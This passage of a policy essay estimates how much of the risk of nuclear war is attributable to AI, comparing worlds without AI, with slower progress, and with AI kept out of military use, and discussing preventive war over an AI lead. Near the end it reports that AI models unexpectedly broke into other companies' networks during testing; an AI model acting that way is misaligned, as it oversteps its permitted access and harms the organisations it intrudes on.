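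The comparison world must therefore start with China and the United States exactly as they were in 2012, but by 2026 they can differ from how they are in our world. The minimal-rewrite rule has the same implication because, as Levy notes, it limits only the change an analyst makes at the start, not the size of the consequences. Neither rule determines whether the rivalry would be milder, so the analyst has to forecast it from 2012 onwards, as she would forecast any future.

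The rivalry between the US and China would plausibly be milder in a world without advanced AI. In October 2022 the US restricted the sale to China of advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, which it would have had less reason to do if nobody had been training large neural networks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Such a programme would make no sense in the comparison world.

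The case that the United States and China would quarrel over something else without AI seems stronger, at least for Taiwan. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and during the crisis of 1958 American commanders planned for nuclear strikes on mainland China. Washington restricted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with AI. China's economy grew from about 7% of the size of America's in 1990 to about 70% by the early 2020s, according to *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021). The paper tried to measure how much particular events had mattered to the relationship. It drew on interviews with 15 experts, sorted expert opinion into four schools, and estimated how each school would revise its forecasts if some past American policy had been different. In the school most worried about China,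 the estimated probability of a Chinese military attack within ten years fell from 39% to 32% if Taiwan had prepared its defences better. The estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only three points if the United States had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

These results fit a deep-rooted rivalry, but they are weak evidence. The numbers are the researchers' own guesses at what experts believe, and a change in policy is a much smaller departure from the real world than the absence of a technology.

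AI's demand for chips could also make a war over Taiwan less likely. Some people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that China won't attack factories it depends on and that America won't abandon them. Without AI, the factories would be less valuable and would protect Taiwan less, so the risk of war there might be greater in the comparison world.

An analyst who can't decide between these possibilities can use them all. Virmajoki recommends mapping a set of possible histories instead of defending a single one, which for P₀ means taking a weighted average. Suppose the analyst gives a 60% chance to a rivalry as tense as today's, with a nuclear war risk of 3.3%, and a 40% chance to a milder one, with a risk of 2.55%. P₀ is then 3%. If the risk in the actual world is 5%, AI's share of it is 40%. If she had assumed that the rivalry would stay the same, she would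 have found 34%.

The 34% is also a legitimate figure if she labels it. It excludes any effect AI has on nuclear risk by worsening relations between the two powers. Virmajoki sees no general rule for when to hold such an intermediate factor fixed and asks only that people say whether they have. An estimate of AI's overall role should let relations change, because AI adds to the risk if it makes the two powers more hostile.

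It also helps to ask both when the rivalry between China and America became inevitable and when a milder relationship became impossible. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome had become impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw much more room for chance when they answered the second. Someone who asks only when the rivalry between China and America became inevitable will probably hear that AI made little difference to it.

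### Fogel's railroads

Economic historians have made the same kind of comparison for railroads. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without railroads and estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by other means. This extra cost is called the "social saving" from railroads, and Tim Leunig's review of the idea treats Fogel's book as its pioneering application to a technology. The saving was at most 5% of national product, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*, although most economic historians had once taken it for granted that railroads made the nineteenth-century American economy what it was.

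The figure is small because Fogel let people adapt. In his world they ship goods by river, canal and wagon. According to National Review's account of his reasoning, wagons were so expensive that farming would have been profitable only within about forty miles of navigable water. But 76% of the country's farmland was already within that distance of the waterways of 1890 or of canals that companies had dug and later abandoned. Fogel then added some 5,000 miles of new canals and considered better roads. If he had removed the railroads without allowing any substitute, he would have found an economy in collapse.

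Some of Fogel's critics think he removed too little. To price transport without railroads, he had to assume how the shipping business would have developed, and he assumed it would have been competitive. The economist Thomas Holmes objects that railroads were the competition, and that without them boat owners and dock workers might have charged more and resisted new equipment. If so, Fogel removed the railroads but kept the low freight rates they had helped bring about.

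Others think Fogel allowed too much. He suggested that without railroads Americans might have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology to build cars would also have had the technology to build railroads. Tetlock and Belkin add that a theory of innovation that implies cars fifty years earlier should imply railroads too. Virmajoki thinks this demands too much, because we can stipulate that there are no railroads and keep all our theories about how the world works. He is right that their absence needs no explanation, but Elster's point still counts against the substitutes, because the theory of innovation Fogel relies on for the early car would also imply railroads.

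Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. An analyst removes too little if she takes away neural networks but leaves today's chip industry, whose size and strategic importance owe a great deal to demand for AI. She allows too much if she supposes that, without deep learning, engineers would have found another way to identify missile launchers in satellite images just as well. She would then have to explain why demand strong enough to produce that substitute didn't also produce deep learning. Levy suggests that Fogel could avoid this problem by naming an obstacle, such as a law or a financial rule, that blocks railroads but not their substitutes. A limit on how far neural networks can improve serves the same purpose for AI, because programmers could still write rules by hand and make progress at about the same pace as before 2012.

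Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* draws from Fogel's work the lesson that people easily overstate the benefits of new things. They may overstate the dangers for the same reason, by forgetting what would have existed instead. But the small saving from railroads doesn't imply that AI's share of nuclear war risk is small. If canals could do nine tenths of what railroads did, the economy would keep most of the benefit, but a substitute for AI that is nine tenths as good could leave a much smaller fraction of the danger. Suppose a country relies on ten submarines for retaliation, and its enemy dares to strike only if it can find all ten. If the enemy finds each submarine with 99% probability, independently of the others, it finds them all 90% of the time. With a cruder tool that finds each with 90% probability, it finds them all only 35% of the time, which is less than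 half as often.

### War over a lead in AI

Most routes from AI to nuclear war have some counterpart in a world without advanced AI, where forgers can still splice tape, ships still carry automatic guns, and navies still listen for submarines. The exception is a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, which could not happen in that world. The other baselines leave this danger at least partly in place. Slower progress may only postpone it, and a world without military AI still has civilian AI to fight over. Even the 2022 departure may not remove it completely, since deep learning without better language models might still lead to something that governments would fight over.

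Owen Cotton-Barratt sets out the reasoning behind such a war in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which concerns a period when AI automates scientific research. He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's question of why rational governments ever fight, when war is so wasteful that some peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. One of Fearon's answers is that governments can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. A state that is about to build a superweapon may sincerely promise never to use it, but its rival can't be sure. States now keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with one another again and can punish cheating, but a country far enough ahead in AI might be beyond punishment. A government that saw itself falling behind could then decide to fight while it still had a chance.

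Rapid progress would raise the risk of war in other ways. Governments would have more to hide and would know less about each other's strength. Technology that might one day destroy a country's retaliatory forces could lead to war before it worked, because that country would have a reason to attack before it lost its deterrent.

Cotton-Barratt also offers a rough starting point for people who have no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk. They might think a tenfold decrease as likely as a tenfold increase. He says this would still be alarming. If the yearly hazard without AI is h, the expected hazard with AI is the average of 10h and 0.1h, or 5.05h. AI's share of the risk is then about 80%, even though AI is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it.

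In the same example, AI's share of the risk is 90% if AI multiplies the hazard by ten and −900% if it divides the hazard by ten. The average of those two shares is −405%, which could be misread to mean that AI makes us much safer. An analyst who is unsure about AI's effect therefore has to average the probabilities first and then compute the share.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. They argue that a state has a motive to attack if it thinks AGI would let its rival take control of everyone else, whether or not this is true. They imagine a government that wrongly suspects a data centre of training the most advanced AI so far and considers firing missiles at it, risking nuclear escalation.

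They doubt, however, that any country could get such a lead. It might have to be a large one, since an AI system thirty steps beyond today's might overwhelm an opponent's system at step fifteen, but perhaps not one at step twenty-nine. A large lead is also hard to keep, because spies can steal a finished model and competitors can train their own systems on its answers. Fearon, whose theory Cotton-Barratt uses, doubts that even a superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If these doubts are sound, a well-informed government would have little reason to start a preventive war. But governments are not always well informed, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

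Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Missiles might, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either bombing the other over harmless-looking computer research. There is some precedent for such restraint. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

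However, the same writers point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and that the early stages of this are arguably under way, since AI systems now do much of the engineering for new ones. Officials' disbelief may therefore not last, and it is the weakest of the reasons for calm, with fear of nuclear retaliation a stronger one.

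Multiplying these judgements together, again with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on them. Suppose there is a 20% chance over twenty years that one nuclear power becomes convinced its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, a 10% chance that it then attacks, and a 30% chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. This route adds 0.6 percentage points, which is 12% of a total risk of 5%. A sceptic might put the chance of an attack at only 2%, in which case the route adds 0.12 points, or 2.4% of the total. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, and we have no historical record of wars over AI that would help us choose between them.

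Removing the route may also lower the risk by less than the route contributes. Levy doubts that Europe would have stayed at peace if Franz Ferdinand had survived. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and by 1917 they would have had even more reason to fight before it was too late. A different event can thus lead to a similar war. In a world without AI, a government might go to war because it feared its rival's economic growth or a new missile defence. If a quarter of the wars over AI would have happened anyway for such reasons, removing the route lowers the risk by 0.45 points, not 0.6.

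### What a government can conclude

Suppose AI's share of nuclear war risk is estimated at 40%, compared with a world in which deep learning stalled in 2012. A government can reasonably conclude that AI belongs near the top of its nuclear agenda, and that its arms control negotiators and the people who run its warning centres need to understand the technology. But the 40% is the share attributable to AI, and no available policy would reduce the risk by that much.

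One of the most forceful proposals for restraining AI is mutual deterrence, in which the great powers threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to slow AI down but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on a few large data centres that an enemy could hit. Cotton-Barratt would welcome a lasting slowdown but finds it hard to name anything that would cause one.

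Some measures could reduce the risk of war without removing any AI. Cotton-Barratt suggests that governments reach an early agreement on how to share the power that comes from AI, so that a country that falls behind always has a better option than war. If such an agreement held, it could prevent some of the wars over a lead in AI while the technology kept advancing. To estimate how many, an analyst would need an avoidable share, which compares two worlds that are identical until today rather than until 2012.

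## Comparing with slower AI progress

A government considering whether to slow AI progress needs a baseline in which AI still arrives, but later or more gradually. Comparing the actual world with this baseline gives the share of nuclear war risk that slower progress could avoid.

### Four kinds of slowdown

The simplest version is a fixed delay, in which every future system appears the same number of years late. If armed forces would have got an AI tool for finding mobile missile launchers in 2030, a ten-year delay means they get an equally effective tool in 2040. The delay postpones the threat to retaliatory forces and the moment when one power might seem about to gain a decisive lead. It does not affect false alarms from tools that warning centres already use.

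If AI progress is slower, systems that are further off are delayed by more. At half the pace, a system due in one year arrives one year late, and a system due in ten years arrives ten years late. The slower pace therefore hardly changes the dangers of the next few months but postpones distant ones by years. Each stage also lasts twice as long, including any stage at which AI can find most of a country's submarines and nobody has yet worked out how to hide them again.

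A halt in AI progress at today's level would rule out models more capable than those of December 2026 and, if it held, prevent a race to superintelligence. But armed forces take years to adopt commercial technology, so they would keep building today's models into drones, planning software and warning centres. The risk of a false alarm, or of a conventional war that moves too fast for officials, could keep rising long after research had stopped. An analyst who holds AI's yearly hazard at its 2026 value is therefore also assuming that armed forces stop adopting AI.

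In these three worlds everyone slows down together. When only one country does, the effect depends on which one. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that America leads China in AI "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the trailing country slows down, the gap widens, and its government has more reason to fear that the other will overpower it. Tighter American controls on chip exports would be meant to cause this kind of slowdown. If the leader slows down, the gap narrows and may reverse. A country that is nine months ahead and stops for two years, while its rival continues at the same pace, ends up fifteen months behind. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen such shifts in power as a cause of war. A one-country slowdown could therefore make rivalry more dangerous even if it made that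 country's own weapons and warning systems safer.

### Delay and removal

A delay and a removal can look alike over a few years and very different over a century. Let b be the yearly hazard of nuclear war if AI made no further progress, and let a be the extra yearly hazard that new AI systems would add, starting now. For the moment both are constant. Over a horizon of T years, with a delay of D years that is shorter than T, the hazards add up to:

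- (b + a) × T in the actual world
- b × T + a × (T − D) with the delay
- b × T if the new systems never arrive

The delay removes a × D, and never building the systems removes a × T. A ten-year delay thus removes ten years of AI's added hazard, whatever the horizon. As a fraction of everything that new AI would add, that is D / T, or half over twenty years and a tenth over a hundred. As a fraction of the whole hazard, it is

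a × D / ((a + b) × T)

which also shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

If the time horizon is no longer than the delay, the new systems are absent for the whole period whether they are delayed or never built, so both comparisons give the same answer. Over a ten-year horizon, for example, a ten-year delay looks as good as never building the systems. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a longer horizon before presenting that result to a minister.

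In terms of probability, the reduction is

exp(−(a + b) × T) × (exp(a × D) − 1)

The second factor is the same for any horizon, but the first shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so even the number of percentage points saved eventually dwindles. The delay still has value, because people are safer throughout those ten years, and if a war comes ten years later than it would have, they have had ten more years without it. A share of risk up to a distant date doesn't capture this benefit, so an analyst advising on a delay might also report the risk for each decade.

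### When the hazard rises and falls

The constant a is convenient but unlikely. Suppose instead that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced AI is. A world with a delay of D years then spends D extra years at today's level, and when the horizon ends it has not yet reached the last D years of the actual path. Everything in between happens in both worlds and cancels out. The delay removes

(the hazard summed over the last D years of the horizon) − D × (today's yearly hazard)

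If the danger grows steadily, the delay removes much of the risk, because the last years of the horizon are the most dangerous. If the danger peaks and then falls, the amount of risk removed depends on where the horizon ends.

A peak in the hazard is quite plausible. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise before AI tools that could reduce it, such as those for inspecting arms, negotiating agreements and holding leaders to account, are good enough and trusted enough to use. If the dangerous years are the 2030s, and these tools then bring the hazard below today's, the effect of a ten-year delay depends on the horizon. With a horizon of 2040, the delay appears to reduce the risk greatly, because the delayed world has not yet entered its dangerous decade. With a horizon of 2100, both worlds have been through that decade, but the delayed world has spent ten more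 years at today's hazard and ten fewer at the lower one, so the delay has raised the total risk.

A lower rate of progress stretches the peak, and whether this is bad depends on where the danger comes from. Say that AI has to pass through a dangerous stretch of W units of progress, at a speed of v units per year, and that the yearly hazard during it is c × vⁿ, where c is a constant. The passage takes W / v years, so the total hazard is

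c × W × vⁿ⁻¹

If n is 0, the danger comes from the situation itself, such as submarines that an enemy can find, and lasts as long as the situation does, so halving the speed of AI progress doubles the total hazard. If n is 1, halving the speed halves the yearly hazard but makes the transition take twice as long, so the total stays the same. Going slower reduces the total only if n is greater than 1. At n = 2, halving the speed halves the total.

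The danger of rapid change favours a slowdown by itself only if the yearly danger grows more than in proportion to the speed. People who want to slow AI down often argue that rapid change is dangerous because governments hide more from each other and leaders misunderstand what is going on, but this implies only that n is above zero. Nobody has measured n, and it may well differ between routes.

The case for delay is stronger if people can prepare in the meantime. Some preparations take the same number of years however fast AI advances. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first START treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991. A new class of missile submarine takes well over a decade to design and build. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers developed their procedures for managing nuclear risk over decades, and that no equivalent yet exists for AI more advanced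 than humans. They also quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, about ninety years' worth of progress would happen during nine years of treaty negotiations, so the treaty would regulate outdated technology.

Much of the value of a slowdown depends on whether governments would prepare for AI they haven't seen. Suppose preparation reduces AI's added hazard by 7% every year, whether or not the new systems have arrived. After a ten-year delay, the systems would be about half as dangerous on arrival as they would have been without the delay. Over a very long horizon, the delay then removes about half of all the hazard that AI would have added, and unlike D / T, this fraction doesn't shrink as the horizon lengthens. But if governments start to prepare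 only once they see the systems, the hazard starts at its full level with or without the delay and declines from there. In that case, the delay postpones the hazard but, over a long horizon, removes almost none of it.

### Whether slowing down would lower the risk

Recent diplomacy gives some reason to think that governments would use extra time. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it would meet by November. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials would still need time to decide what counts as involvement,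 write it into orders and find a way to check that the other side has done the same.

The best reply is that alarm about AI led to these talks. The two presidents reached their agreements while AI was advancing faster than ever, and if it had stalled in 2024 they might have had little to discuss. If a slowdown made people less worried, they could waste the extra time. This seems a good objection to a slowdown that comes before leaders are worried, but it is weaker now. Cotton-Barratt likewise thinks a pause could definitely help if it were well timed and people used it to reach a common understanding of the strategic situation.

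A slowdown might also reduce racing. A government in a hurry has less time to test a warning system before relying on it, and its hurry gives its rival a reason to hurry too. The usual objection is that a country that slows down alone will lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against this objection, present it as a table of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

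They reply that the table leaves out much of the danger of the race itself, including nuclear war. If any race, even by one country, lowered both countries' payoffs by 1.5 (an invented figure) because it raised the risk of war, a country racing alone would get 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both raced, each would get 0.5, while a country that held back alone would get −1.5. Racing would then make sense only for a government that expected its rival to race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make American restraint less risky than it sounds. However, Trump said in the same September speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and an official in Beijing who took him at his word would have little reason to expect American restraint.

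AI companies face a similar problem. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September urging developers to slow down, and that other major developers backed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, agreed, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that slowing down is harder than agreeing to it.

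Some people worry that slower AI progress would prolong a dangerous rivalry. Within a fixed period such as the 2030s, that would happen only if faster progress would have ended the rivalry early, perhaps through a settlement that AI helped to negotiate and verify, or because one country came to dominate. Anyone who expects such an early end should also count the risk of a preventive war on the way there.

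Secret work is a more serious problem, especially for a halt. Cotton-Barratt warns that a temporary pause could do harm if some states kept working on AI during it, or if progress afterwards came in a burst. Researchers could spend a two-year pause improving their algorithms and designing chips, and then make several years of progress in a few months. The largest training runs are harder to hide, because they need big data centres, which use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. A halt is also easier to check than a slower rate, because any large training run breaks it, whereas inspectors enforcing a slower rate have to measure how fast AI is progressing. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Inspections would make large violations much riskier but would probably miss small ones.

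If a government suspected a violation, it might attack. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over banned weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned in the 1990s. A halt in AI research would create a similar pretext, and the suspect might have nuclear weapons. Defenders of a halt can reply that governments would have reasons to bomb data centres even without one, because they fear a rival's lead, and that inspectors can settle some suspicions that would otherwise grow. A treaty could also punish cheating by cutting off the supply of chips. These replies are fairly convincing if both powers have accepted the halt and can inspect it, but much less so if one power tries to impose it on the other. An imposed halt could easily be more dangerous than no halt.

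A gradual slowdown shared by the leading countries seems more likely to lower the risk of nuclear war than to raise it, mainly because it gives more time to prepare. It is unclear whether a pause in one country would raise or lower the risk, so an analyst's range of estimates should include negative values.

### Slower than what?

Slower AI progress has to be defined relative to a reference pace, and the actual pace is changing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks examining data on released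 and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

The factor of two is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. According to Lorica, the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Well-specified tasks have clear right answers, but much military work does not, so the danger to submarines or warning centres may not be growing at the same rate as the benchmark scores.

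Even so, the estimate changes what a slowdown means. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2025, "half the current pace" is the 2025 pace. For an analyst who made her forecast in 2025 and assumed steady progress, the slower world would be the same as the actual one. For an analyst forecasting in December 2026, the slowdown would halve future progress up to any given date. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.4, half the current pace is 0.7 times the 2025 pace, which both analysts would call slow.

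At the doubled speed, a two-year pause likewise holds back as much progress as a four-year pause would have before. The acceleration may also continue, since Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. "Current trends" is therefore too vague to define a reference path. It is better to name some capabilities and their expected arrival dates, such as reliable tracking of mobile launchers by 2031, and then say how much later each would arrive in the slower world. If the analyst isn't sure which path the actual world is on, she can average P₁ and P₂ over several paths.

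### Proposals for slowing or pausing AI

Several American politicians have proposed laws that would slow AI down. None was in force by early December 2026.

Of these bills, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the pace of AI progress. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (the only Republican behind the draft) and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the wording (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the act would let a federal AI centre require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to AI development. The centre could also require meaningful human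 oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

The matching baseline is slower progress in one country. How much slower would depend on the bounds, which the centre would set later. METR's figures suggest a rough lower limit. If AI's help accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of research, and can simply be subtracted, research without it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. A ban on full automation would still leave companies a good deal of help from AI, so the actual pace would be between 1.2 and 2 times the old one. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. At the doubled pace, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

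Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office. In effect, the ban would set a permanent ceiling somewhat above today's level. The bill had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

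An earlier draft from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Companies could still use their existing data centres, improve their algorithms and build abroad, so AI progress would slow rather than stop, and it might slow only a little at first. Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the recent acceleration.

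All three proposals would bind US companies but not Chinese ones, so an analyst who compares them with a worldwide slowdown will misjudge their effect. Suppose the risk is 5% if nothing changes, 4.5% if both countries slow down, and 5.1% if only the United States does. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that China follows, P₂ is 4.92% and the avoidable share is 1.6%. Assuming a worldwide slowdown would have given her 10%. Most of the bill's value in this example depends on whether China slows down too, so she should find out whether the bill would make that more likely before she refines the other numbers.

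## Comparing with AI kept out of military use

Governments have more control over what their armed forces use than over the pace of AI research, so a ban on military AI can look more practical than a slowdown. The comparison world for such a ban is one where only civilians use AI. However, people who want to keep AI away from nuclear war may have at least three different bans in mind, which would remove very different amounts of risk.

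### Three kinds of exclusion

Under launch-only exclusion, no AI system may decide to fire a nuclear weapon. AI may still do everything else, including the analysis that leads a president to believe missiles are on their way. Nuclear-only exclusion also removes AI from nuclear command and warning systems. Full exclusion removes it from all the work of armed forces and intelligence services, from hunting submarines to drafting reports.

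The table lists some events that could lead towards nuclear war and shows which of them could still happen under each kind of exclusion.

| Event | Launch-only | Nuclear-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system decides by itself to fire nuclear missiles | No | No | No |
| An AI tool in a warning centre reports an attack that isn't happening | Yes | No | No |
| Drones guided by AI hit a base for nuclear bombers | Yes | Yes | No |
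| A military analyst's chatbot invents a dangerous cargo | Yes | Yes | No |
| A private forger fakes a president's speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One power fears another's lead in civilian AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose, as before, that the risk of nuclear war over twenty years is 5%. Launch-only exclusion might lower it to 4.9%, nuclear-only exclusion to 4.5% and full exclusion to 4%. AI's share of the risk is then 2%, 10% or 20%, and all three figures could be labeled "no military AI". The 2% figure is small because no nuclear power is known to let AI make the launch decision today. Almost all the value of launch-only exclusion comes from preventing governments from delegating that decision later.

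Nuclear-only exclusion is the hardest of the three to define. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once at sea. It is a nuclear weapon with AI in it but not a command or warning system, so the analyst has to specify whether the exclusion covers it. American early-warning satellites raise a similar problem, because they detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. A ban on AI in nuclear warning may or may not cover software that classifies their images if that software also serves missile defence.

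Nuclear-only exclusion could even raise the risk. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that AI can recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people, which could give leaders more time to decide and calm a crisis. She weighs this against the danger of false alarms and the shortage of data from real nuclear crises for training such a system. If the extra time matters more than these problems, P₀ is above 5% and the share is negative. Launch-only exclusion would keep the extra time.

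An intelligence service that has relied on AI to read satellite images for ten years may have few people left who can read them well. If it lost the software tomorrow, it would probably make more mistakes for some years than a service that had never used AI. The avoidable share of the risk would then be smaller than the attributable share.

### How AI outside nuclear systems can lead to nuclear war

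The case for looking beyond nuclear systems comes from *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They distinguish AI in nuclear command, AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and AI in the rest of the armed forces. Their paper covers the last of these and describes two ways such AI could lead to nuclear use.

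One way military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war is through decision-support systems, which process more data than a staff could read. Some organise information, some predict events and some recommend actions. Even a system that only organises information can influence a decision, because a commander may draw a more alarming conclusion from one layout or choice of words than from another. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias, and checking is hardest when time is short or nobody can see how the system reached its answer. Mysteries, such as whether an enemy is bluffing, matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, and Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI copes less well with them than with puzzles, such as where a missile will land.

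The other way is through conventional weapons and sensors that can threaten retaliatory forces, such as a drone that uses AI to find mobile missile launchers. Such a drone gives the launchers' owner a reason to fire early, and it may also make the government using it bolder. Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drone attacks among the aerial attacks that might justify a nuclear response.

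Both dangers are greater where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and some American stealth bombers that carry nuclear weapons also train for strikes on ships. SIPRI gives the example of a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both kinds of forces. The attacker may only want to disrupt a conventional campaign, but the victim may respond as if the attacker were trying to disarm it. This can happen even if no AI is used in nuclear weapons systems, so excluding AI only from those systems would not prevent it.

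This is a good argument that the narrow exclusions miss some routes, but we can't use it to estimate how much risk those routes carry. Chernavskikh and Palayer give no probabilities and describe the subject as underexplored. They also give reasons to think the danger varies between countries. Large and varied arsenals will probably remain able to survive an attack for some time, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan or North Korea may become more vulnerable. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, whereas China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

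Attacks on nuclear infrastructure also don't always lead to nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India struck infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their war in 2025. Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear weapon, and neither has Russia in response to Ukraine's drones. An analyst who assumed that any such strike would probably end in nuclear war would overestimate AI's share of the risk.

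### Blocking some paths and leaving others open

In causal analysis, a path-specific effect is the effect a cause has through some routes but not others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A manufacturer who is about to eliminate this side effect wants to know how well the drug will work without the aspirin. She can't find out by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who don't, because that comparison includes both the drug's direct effect and its effect through aspirin.

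Full exclusion from military use does to AI what the manufacturer wants to do to the drug. AI still exists and still affects politics and the economy, but the paths that run through armed forces and intelligence services are closed. To write this down, let P(m, c) be the probability of nuclear war, where m is 1 if armed forces use AI and 0 if they don't, and c is 1 or 0 in the same way for civilians. The actual world is P(1, 1), the world without advanced AI is P(0, 0), and the world without military AI is P(0, 1). Then

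P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = [P(1, 1) − P(0, 1)] + [P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)]

The first bracket is AI's effect through military use, and the second is the effect that civilian AI would have by itself. If the risks are 5%, 4% and 3%, each effect is one percentage point.

The effect of military AI may depend on whether civilians have AI too. If the risk is 3% in a world without AI and 3.4% in a world where only armed forces have it, military AI adds 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point when civilians also have AI. The effect could be larger with civilian AI if fear of a rival's commercial lead made officials quicker to believe an alarming report. The larger figure is the right one for evaluating a ban on military AI, because civilian AI would remain after the ban.

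The formula also treats civilian AI progress as the same whether or not armed forces use AI. Losing military customers might slow AI companies down, though probably only a little, since they earn most of their money elsewhere. An analyst should still say whether she has held civilian progress fixed or allowed for this slowdown.

### What civilian AI can still do

Synthetic media are the most obvious danger that remains. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). He expected this to affect America's operations and its ability to deter an attack. Fakes can do harm by making people doubt real information as well as by deceiving them. For example, a president may ignore a recorded message from a rival who wants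 to end a crisis because he thinks it might be fake.

Civilian AI cyber tools would also remain in a world that kept AI out of military use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). If criminals had similar tools, they could break into a satellite operator's network, and a government under attack might not be able to tell them from a foreign army. Some governments might encourage such criminals because their own cyber units had given up AI.

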